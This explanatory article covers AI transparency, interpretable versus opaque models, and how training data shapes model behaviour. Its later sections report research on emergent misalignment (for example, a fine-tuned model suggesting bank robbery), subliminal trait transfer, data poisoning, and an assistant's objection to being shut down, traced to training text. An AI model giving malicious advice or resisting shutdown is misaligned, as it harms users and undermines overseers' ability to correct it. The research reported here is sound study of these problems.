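# The limits of AI transparency, the role of training data, and what is lost when models are simplified to be explained

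## What it means for an AI system to be transparent

Transparency in artificial intelligence is the degree to which people can find out what a system is, what its developers trained it on, and why it produces its outputs. It is an issue because developers of modern AI write a procedure that extracts rules from examples, rather than writing the rules themselves. The result is usually more numbers than a person could read. Even so, banks, hospitals and courts act on the predictions of such systems.

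Developers who want people to understand an AI system can build one simple enough to read, or keep a complicated one and describe it in simpler terms. Either approach may lose something, and researchers have argued for 25 years about how much.

### A loan model with three parameters

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan. It holds records of 10,000 past loans. Each record gives the borrower's debt divided by yearly income (call it $d$), the number of late payments in the past two years ($m$), and whether the borrower repaid. These records are the training data. The bank picks a simple formula for a score $s$ and a probability of default $p$:

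$$s = -3 + 4d + 0.5m, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The second half only converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. The numbers −3, 4 and 0.5 are the model's parameters. An applicant who owes half a year's income and has paid late twice scores −3 + 2 + 1 = 0, which means a 50% chance of default. Someone who owes a quarter of a year's income and has never paid late scores −2, which means about a 12% chance.

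A training program, rather than anyone at the bank, chose those three parameters. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the model's predictions with what the borrowers in the records did, shifts each parameter slightly in whichever direction improves the predictions, and repeats this until further shifts stop helping. Predictions improve when the prediction loss, averaged over all the records, goes down. A common choice of loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. If the 12% applicant repays, an outcome to which the model assigned 88%, the loss is about 0.13. If the same applicant defaults, the loss is about 2.1. The more confident the model is in a wrong prediction, the larger the loss.

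Capability is how well the model does its task. The bank should measure it on loans not used in training, since a large enough model can do well on its training records by memorising them. The measure may be accuracy (the share of correct predictions), the average loss on new cases or, for systems that do many things, the score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define a model as any fixed function that turns an input into a prediction, given its parameters. A large language model fits this definition. Its input is a stretch of text, its prediction is a probability for every possible next word fragment, and its parameters number in the billions. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came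 next. The paper's authors take it as an axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical ones, such as Newton's laws, only in size. That may be right by definition, but a model's size determines who can read it.

### What a developer can open

The bank could be open about several things. Publishing the source code, which runs the training and computes the scores, would help a rejected applicant very little, since two banks could run the same code on different records and get different parameters. Publishing the three parameters would help a lot, because the applicant could then recompute the score and check it.

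Publishing a language model's parameters does much less to make it transparent. Many developers release the parameters for download, and anyone who has the file can run and modify the model. But the file is a list of billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer. People usually call a model opaque, or a black box, when no person can follow its full computation, even with every parameter in view.

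Parameters also do not show what data they were learned from. Suppose the bank's records cover only the loans that its officers approved. The weight of 0.5 on late payments then describes late payers whom an officer had judged a good risk, and it may be far too low for applicants in general. Only someone who can see the training data and knows how the bank collected it can notice the problem.

The bank can also explain a single decision without disclosing anything else. It can tell the applicant with the 50% score that the score would have been 27% without the two late payments. This is true, and probably what the applicant most wants to know, but it doesn't show how the model treats anyone else.

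Transparency also covers the developer's conduct, including what the bank tested before it used the model, which faults it found, and who may overrule the result. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, describes a bank loan officer who receives a model's recommendation with the main risk factors highlighted and must then follow, modify or override it. The code, parameters and training data do not show how often officers override the model or whether anybody reviews their decisions.

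Even a small disclosure can matter if it is relevant. American courts use a commercial system called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out that the COMPAS score does not depend on how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. Judges could have learned this from a list of the inputs, without seeing the formula.

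### Where opacity comes from

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*. The first is secrecy, when a company or state hides how its system works to protect a trade secret or stop people from gaming it. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people affected by a system cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between how these systems compute and how people reason. The computation is high-dimensional, meaning that it combines a great many quantities at once, and training does not require it to follow steps that a person would recognise. Burrell's example is a neural network that reads handwritten digits without dividing the task into looking for bars, loops and diagonals, as a person might.

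Disclosure ends secrecy, and an expert can make up for other people's lack of training, but neither does much about the mismatch, which the developer's own engineers also face. Rudin uses "black box" for two of these cases, functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and functions that are proprietary. A commercial language model is usually both. Gambhir and colleagues class such models as impossible to interpret because users have no access to them. This is correct but incomplete, since access would remove only the secrecy.

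### What counts as understanding a model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that even experts with complete access to a model may mean quite different things when they call it "interpretable." He argued that the claim has little content until they specify what they mean.

In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can take its input and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. A person could easily do this for the loan model with a pocket calculator. Size matters more here than the type of model. A deep enough decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction) could be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though decision trees have a reputation for being readable. The path that any one applicant takes through an enormous tree can also be short,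 so a person could check a single decision without understanding the whole tree.

A weaker requirement, which Lipton calls decomposability, is that each part of the model has a meaning. In the loan model, 0.5 is the amount that one late payment adds to the score. A similar formula with ten thousand inputs could still be decomposable, even though nobody could work through it by hand. It would not be decomposable if the inputs were themselves obscure, as they often are when engineers construct them to raise accuracy. The meaning of a weight can also depend on the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency, so someone who read a positive weight in isolation could wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu.

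Lipton adds a third property, algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model settles on a single answer, but there was no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by the same three properties, and caps the depth of its ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable.

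Lipton contrasts all of this with post-hoc explanation, which describes a trained model that was not designed to be readable. The model stays as it is, so its performance does not suffer, but the description can be plausible and wrong. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model explains them in words. The second model was trained on human players' explanations of their own moves, so it produces similar explanations whether or not they reflect why the first model acted. People also give plausible but misleading explanations. Lipton mentions college admissions, where talk of an applicant's "leadership" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

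Researchers don't agree on the terms for this distinction. Ramachandram and colleagues use "interpretability" for how a model works inside and "explainability" for the reasons offered after a decision. Gambhir and colleagues set a much higher standard, calling a model explainable when people can connect its workings to established scientific knowledge. The most important distinction for judging what is lost when models are simplified is between an interpretable model, whose own computation people can read, and a post-hoc explanation of an opaque one.

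### How the idea of a trade-off arose

The belief that readable models predict worse owes much to the statistician Leo Breiman, who described two cultures in his field in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001). One assumes that a fairly simple random process generated the data and estimates its parameters. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well on new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture, thought this had damaged the field, and argued for the second.

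Breiman conceded that the second culture had a drawback, which he called the Occam dilemma after the maxim in favour of simple explanations: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He used decision trees as his evidence, grading them A+ for interpretability but B for prediction. He had once shown a group of Colorado judges a tree of the causes of trial delays, in which one branch singled out a slow district. Afterwards he overheard a judge say he had always known the people there were slow. A random forest combines perhaps 100 trees by majority vote, each grown on a slightly altered copy of the data and with some randomness in which variables it can use at each split. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

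The forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten data sets Breiman reported. The gap varied widely. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising printed letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% in predicting diabetes. These results supported the Occam dilemma, but they compared only one way of growing a tree with one way of growing a forest. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, denies that the dilemma holds in general.

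Breiman thought the trade-off was the wrong question, though people who cite him for it tend to leave that out. He wrote that the goal is "not interpretability, but accurate information", and a readable model that predicts badly may give false information. He showed this with records of 155 hepatitis patients, each with 19 variables. Logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the loan model, misclassified 17.4% of patients, and variables 7 and 11 appeared to be the important ones, judging by its weights. A regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting that everybody survives (20.6%). The random forest was wrong 12.3% of the time. To find out which variables it relied on, Breiman scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the error grew. The error grew most for variables 12 and 17, which were near-duplicates of each other.

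This is a strong example of a readable model misleading its readers. It is a weaker argument for staying with the forest, because the forest also showed how to build a better simple model. Breiman reports that logistic regression on variable 12 alone had an error of 15.7%, lower than with all nineteen variables.

In 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, charted the trade-off for teams it was recruiting to a programme on explainable AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) plots prediction accuracy against explainability, with deep learning at the accurate but unexplainable end and decision trees at the opposite end. The programme aimed to develop techniques that would make models more explainable while keeping their performance high. The research ran for four years from 2017, according to *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm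 and colleagues, 2021).

The chart was a schematic, not a plot of measurements. Its axes had no units, and the slide was labelled "notional". Gunning and Aha also call it notional in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, and write only that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between performance and explainability. A later deck, Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, kept the label and dated the techniques to about 2016. Rudin objected that the chart looks like the result of an experiment on a single data set. She asked which algorithms could have produced it, since a fair test would hardly compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with deep learning from 2018. The chart is evidence of what a well-informed research manager expected in 2016, but not of how much accuracy anyone has to give up to make a model explainable.

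### A worse model or an untrue description

Talk of "the" trade-off also combines two losses that should be measured separately. One is the capability given up so that people can read the model. Suppose the bank uses a forest of 500 trees that misjudges 8 of every 100 new loans. If it replaces the forest with the three-parameter formula and the errors rise to 10, the loss is two more errors per 100 loans. The bank can measure this loss by comparing predictions with what borrowers do. The writer David Weinberger had this loss in mind when he warned against making AI "artificially stupid" for the sake of transparency.

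The bank might instead keep the forest and fit a three-parameter formula, called a surrogate model, to the forest's outputs as a guide to what the forest does. The errors stay at 8, so the bank loses no accuracy. But the explanation may lack faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the forest computes. Repayment records contain no information about faithfulness, so someone has to compare the surrogate with the forest. If the two agree on 90% of applicants, then, as Rudin observes, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and applicants can't tell which group they are in.

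Even a simple model that closely matches a complex model's outputs may not show how the complex model works, because two models can reach the same outputs in different ways. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear in its inputs. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a linear model could use race to compensate for its poor fit even if COMPAS does not use race. The COMPAS formula is proprietary, so outsiders could not check which account was true.

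## How training data determines what a model does

Anyone with the COMPAS formula could check whether it uses race, but could not tell from the formula alone why each input has its weight. For a model fitted by machine learning, the reasons are mostly in the training records.

### From a record to a parameter

To find out which way to shift the loan model's parameters, the training program computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each parameter rose a little. For a single past loan, the gradient for the weight $w$ on late payments comes to $(p-y)m$. Here $p$ and $m$ are again the predicted probability of default and the number of late payments, and $y$ is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. The program moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction:

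$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(p-y)\,m$$

The developer chooses the step size $\eta$, known as the learning rate. If $\eta$ is 0.01, the record of the applicant with two late payments and a predicted risk of 50% raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.51 if the applicant defaulted, or lowers it to 0.49 if the applicant repaid. The record of a borrower who never paid late doesn't change the weight. After enough passes through the records, the upward and downward steps roughly cancel and the weight settles.

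A language model trains in the same way, with each step making the word fragment (or token) that came next in a text slightly more probable in that context. The same billions of parameters produce every prediction, so a step on one text also changes predictions on others. Developers rely on these wider effects, since a model that improved only on sentences it had already seen would be useless, but nobody can list in advance everything a given text will change.

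Developers usually train language models in stages. They first pretrain a model on a huge body of general text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, often of how an assistant should respond. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes pretraining as a function, $\theta = \mathcal{A}(D, M, N)$. The training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ takes a dataset $D$, a number of parameters $M$ and a number of steps $N$, and returns the trained parameters $\theta$.

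### The same code with other records

Least-squares regression, which fits a line by minimising the sum of squared errors, makes this function explicit. If each row of a table $X$ holds one record's inputs (with a column of ones for the intercept) and $y$ lists the outcomes, the fitted parameters are

$$\hat\theta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The right-hand side contains only data. With a single input, the slope is a weighted sum of the outcomes, and each record's weight depends on how far its input lies from the average.

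Suppose a bank has four past borrowers with 0, 1, 2 and 3 late payments, and lost 0%, 4%, 6% and 6% of their loans. The weights for these inputs are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the slope is −0.4 + 0.6 + 1.8 = 2, and the fitted line is $1 + 2x$, where $x$ is the number of late payments. A second bank runs the same code, but it lends to late payers only against good collateral. Its losses on four borrowers with the same numbers of late payments were 3%, 4%, 3% and 0%, so its line is $4 - x$. For an applicant with three late payments, the first bank's system predicts a loss of 7% and the second bank's predicts 1%. The same code has produced two different systems, and the second predicts smaller losses for applicants with more late payments.

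The weights also determine how much each record affects the slope. If the first bank had lost 16% on its fourth borrower instead of 6%, the slope would have risen by 0.3 × 10, from 2 to 5. A neural network has no such formula, so researchers have to retrain it without the record or approximate the effect with influence functions.

### The asthma rule

A mistake very like the second bank's happened in medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a project funded by Cost-Effective HealthCare trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened and reanalyses one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. Each record has 46 features, including age, medical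 history, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

The researchers scored the models by AUC, which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the 1990s, the neural networks did best, leading by about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. On another of the project's datasets, they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

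The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the team's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that lowered their risk.

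Testing could not expose the problem because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. The asthmatics among them also survived at a high rate, so a model scored better if it treated asthma as protective. People could see this rule only in a model they could read. Caruana and colleagues are certain that the neural networks had learned it too, which is a safe inference even though nobody could look it up in the weights.

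The team could have repaired the networks, for example by deleting the asthma input, but they worried about patterns they had not found. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

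Twenty years later, a readable model no longer had to perform worse than a less readable one. On the same patients, logistic regression scored 0.843, a random forest 0.846 and LogitBoost, another tree-based method, 0.849. A generalized additive model, which adds up one plotted curve per input, scored 0.854, or 0.858 with a few curves for pairs of inputs added. The model with pairs again associated asthma with lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The curve for heart rate was also strange. The dataset had no recorded rates between 40 and 120, apparently because normal values had been entered as zero.

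In a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers, who want to know which patients will die given the care they actually receive. A doctor deciding on that care needs to know how patients would fare without it, which the records do not show.

### Narrow training that changes general conduct

In the pneumonia case, people could trace an odd rule to the fact behind it. In language models, a few thousand examples can change behavior on subjects the examples never mention. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment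 is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this happened only with code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set and asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The subtly wrong answers, which are harder to catch by skimming the data, produced slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

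The apparent purpose of the examples matters as well as their content. In the original experiments, the insecure code did not cause the effect when it was requested for teaching, as Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*.

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why the change is so general. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. One feature that had become more active responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced them. On this account, the model learned many characters from its pretraining text, including villains, who are more likely to give bad advice. Acting more like a villain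 is an easy way for the model to lower its loss on the new examples, but it also changes the model's answers on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the relevant internal structure before any misaligned model existed, which supports the claim that the character came first. If this is right, the misalignment comes partly from the 6,000 examples and partly from the pretraining data.

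Later work has made the effect stronger and easier to measure. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* criticises an insecure-code model for being misaligned in only 6% of its responses and incoherent in 33%. Models trained on the paper's new datasets of harmful advice reached 40% misalignment with 99% coherence, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

Paulo and colleagues asked whether every bad example contributes equally to misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples changed little. Removing the fifth they estimated to be most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. These are averages over 12 training runs each, so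 the differences are unlikely to be noise. Training on 5% of the examples, about 300, was enough to match the full dataset, but the rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which examples the researchers chose.

Mixing in good data reduces misalignment, though how much depends on the subject. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment when 75% of the coding answers were insecure, but with health advice, 25% bad answers were enough. They note that deliberate poisoning can work with much smaller fractions. The villain feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The damage is also easy to undo, at least in this form. About 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment that 6,000 insecure ones had caused.

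In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Part of the misalignment researchers measure may therefore come from the weakening of earlier safety training, which almost any further training can cause. Wang and colleagues found a clear difference between the effects of correct and incorrect answers, which suggests that this weakening is not the main cause.

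### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from examples in which even a careful reader would find nothing wrong, unlike the examples in the experiments above. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of random numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the model on the numbers alone. The student came to favour the same animal, an effect they called subliminal learning.

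Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They kept only teacher outputs that consisted entirely of three-digit numbers and separators, with 10,000 examples per dataset. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as which animal is its favourite. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when both training and testing used its standard opening instruction, which identifies it as Qwen. The figure reached 97.9% with an instruction that identified it as ChatGPT.

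The effect was fragile. Like many researchers, they had fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA uses

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

in which $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, and the rank $r$ sets how much the add-on can express. Under the Qwen instruction, the wolf preference stood at 1.0% with rank 2, 50.4% with rank 32 and 22.0% with rank 256, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also disappeared almost entirely (12.9%) when they trained the model with that instruction and tested it without one. Llama 3.1 showed no effect at all.

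So subliminal learning is probably an unreliable way to transmit a trait, but it is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to understand a model by inspecting its data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, point out that standard audits would not catch the signal. But they found that the gradients of such data correlate with the trait the researchers induced in the teacher, which suggests that an auditor might detect the trait by running the data through a model instead of reading it. What a model learns from a dataset also depends partly on the model. Transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same base model, although broad sets of questions can carry a trait between different models, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

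### Changing the pretraining text

Fine-tuning experiments take little compute, but they start from a model that has already done most of its learning. The cleanest way to isolate the effect of pretraining data is to train several models from scratch and change only the text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which was 8 to 9% of the total. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about this subject without answer choices, and their general abilities did not suffer. This gap in knowledge largely remained after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed.

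Removing whole documents is imprecise, because a model can learn a skill from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual medical tokens from the training data. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. An unfiltered model could match the filtered one on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training compute, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents instead.

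These studies concern knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied conduct, asking whether training a model on text about misbehaving AI systems makes it more likely to misbehave. They trained four models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters each. One used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's training data and well in the other's. The researchers then tested each model on thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one set of scenarios but not those in a second, held-out set.

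| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the most convincing because the score fell to 6% on scenarios that the added documents did not cover, far below the 50% that a model would score by choosing at random between the two options. The 45% and 51% are close to 50%, so they may partly reflect small models with no strong tendency either way, and the harmful documents had no effect on the held-out scenarios.

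The difference also persisted after further training. After identical fine-tuning, and when told to behave well, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. It also scored about four percentage points lower on standard benchmarks. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also behaved better after fine-tuning than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away. They could afford only one training run per condition and did not test reinforcement learning, so the effect may not be as large in a leading commercial model.

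### Whether the dataset is the model

In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, James Betker (2023) reached the strongest conclusion one could draw from all this, before most of these experiments took place. Betker had trained many image and text generators during almost a year at OpenAI, and found that quite different designs trained on the same data produced the same images, given enough parameters and training time. Betker concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and that a name like ChatGPT or Claude really refers to a dataset.

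The post reports an impression, not measurements, but some of the evidence above supports it. In the pneumonia study, a rule learner, a logistic regression and an additive model all learned the asthma pattern, and the five methods that Caruana and colleagues compared differed by less than 0.02 in AUC. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, and none gave clearly better behavior for the same training loss.

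The wolf experiment is a counterexample to the claim that settings don't matter. Nief and colleagues kept the starting model and the kind of data fixed, changed the size of the add-on, and moved the result from 1% to 50%. Betker could fairly answer that the thesis concerns models with enough parameters and long enough training, and that a brief fine-tuning run meets neither condition. But much of what users notice in a commercial assistant comes from the later stages of training.

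Even in pretraining, the same text can make a small model worse and a larger one better. Mohri and colleagues took 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared training on all of it with training on five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50%. For a model of 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions gave better results, and longer training did not look likely to change that. For models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave better results than all five. Even documents with their words in random order, which made the smallest model worse, helped a larger one after enough training. These results are compatible with Betker's thesis in the limit of unlimited computing, but every real model is trained with a finite amount.

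The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the model it starts from. Fine-tuning on insecure code caused emergent misalignment in Qwen-Coder-32B but not in Qwen-32B, a general model of the same size, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that the most influential bad examples differ between model families. Both results could be consistent with Betker's view, since these models had different data earlier in their training, but only if "the dataset" means everything a model ever trained on, in order.

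A model's abilities also depend, less obviously, on the objective, meaning what training rewards. In one version of their experiment, Rathi and Radford left the medical words in the text, so the model still read them, but did not count its errors in predicting them. This too suppressed medical ability, even though only the loss differed from ordinary training.

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and a grader, the model writes answers, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The model thus produces much of its own training data, and what it produces depends on its current parameters. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini this way with two graders, one that rewarded accurate answers and one that rewarded inaccurate ones. Training with the second grader caused emergent misalignment, although the model received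 only scores and no examples of bad answers. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the standard one. Earlier safety training made no such difference when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples. They suspect that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own output.

Current developers rely heavily on such methods. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered its pretraining text and then used two teacher models, one trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and the other trained for safety. They combined the two by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and learns from the teachers' assessment of it. The final model therefore learned partly from text written by a model.

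Counting all of this generated text as part of the dataset would make the thesis nearly true, but we could no longer attribute behaviour to the data rather than to the objective or the starting model, because those produced the generated text. A more modest version holds up well. Among large models that train for a long time to predict a fixed body of text, differences in the text explain most of the differences in what the models know and much of how they behave.

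### What code and parameters leave out

Even the modest version limits transparency, because a model's code and parameters may not show which records produced it. The first bank's line, $1 + 2x$, would also have resulted from losses of 1%, 3%, 5% and 7%, and the second bank's line has no term for collateral.

In the pneumonia case, neither the model nor the data contained the explanation, because none of the 46 features recorded intensive care. The team could see from the readable rule that something had to be explained, but they needed doctors who knew how hospitals treated asthmatics to explain it.

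The four models that Tice and colleagues trained have the same architecture, and each is a file of 6.9 billion numbers. Outsiders who download one can measure how often it chooses the misaligned action, but they have to rely on the documents the researchers published to learn that 1% of its pretraining text consisted of invented stories about well-behaved AI. Even the complete dataset for a student model trained on number lists would look harmless unless its publisher also disclosed which model wrote the numbers and under what instructions. If reinforcement learning shaped the behaviour, an outsider would need the tasks, the grader and the model from before that stage, because the finished parameters show only the result of the training.

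## Tracing behaviour to training data, and what developers disclose

Reading a model's complete training set does not show which parts of it produced a particular answer. Training-data attribution is the attempt to identify them. Researchers usually start by asking how the output would change if a given example had been absent. They can find out by deleting the example, retraining the model and comparing the results. That takes a moment for the bank's regression line, but a language model may have billions of examples, and each would require a complete new training run. Researchers therefore try to estimate the change without retraining.

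### The influence of a single example

Statisticians developed the influence function in the 1970s. It measures how fast an output changes as one example's weight in the training loss changes. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write it as

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*)$$

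Here $z$ is the training example, $\theta^*$ are the trained parameters, and $f$ is the output being studied, such as the model's loss on one answer. The term on the right is the gradient of the loss on the example, which gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in every direction. Its inverse converts the push into a movement. The parameters move far in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where it curves sharply, because moving there would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. The term on the left converts the movement into a change in the output. Deleting one of $N$ examples removes a weight of $1/N$, so the predicted change is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$.

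Suppose a model has a single parameter, fitted to the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 by minimising half the average squared distance to them. The best value is their mean, 10, and we can take the parameter itself as the output. The gradient for the number 30 is 10 − 30 = −20 and the Hessian is 1, so the influence is 20. Deleting 30 should therefore lower the mean by 20/5 = 4, to 6. The true mean of the remaining four numbers is 5.

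The estimate is off because it extends a straight line. If 30 gets an extra weight of $\epsilon$, the mean becomes $(10+30\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$. This curve has a slope of 20 at $\epsilon=0$, but it falls below that line as 30 loses weight and the other numbers count for more. With a million numbers instead of five, the error in estimating the effect of deleting one would be negligible.

The effect of deleting a group is harder to estimate. The separate estimates for 8 and 30 add up to a drop of 3.6 in the mean, but deleting both lowers it by 6. Deleting the 8 alone raises the mean from 10 to 10.5, while deleting it after the 30 has been removed lowers the mean from 5 to 4. An example's influence therefore depends on what else is in the data.

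### Methods for large models

The Hessian was one number for the mean, but for a model with 7 billion parameters it has 49 billion billion entries, which nobody can store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact part would be a million by a million, while EK-FAC needs only two matrices of about 1,000 by 1,000. This let them apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, although they could search only a fraction of the pretraining text.

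In one test, researchers looked for the training text behind an AI assistant's objection to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the objection but were about unrelated things, including Israeli coalition politics. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal is sorry that the crew must leave. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. The larger model seems to have learned from passages with a similar theme, not just similar words.

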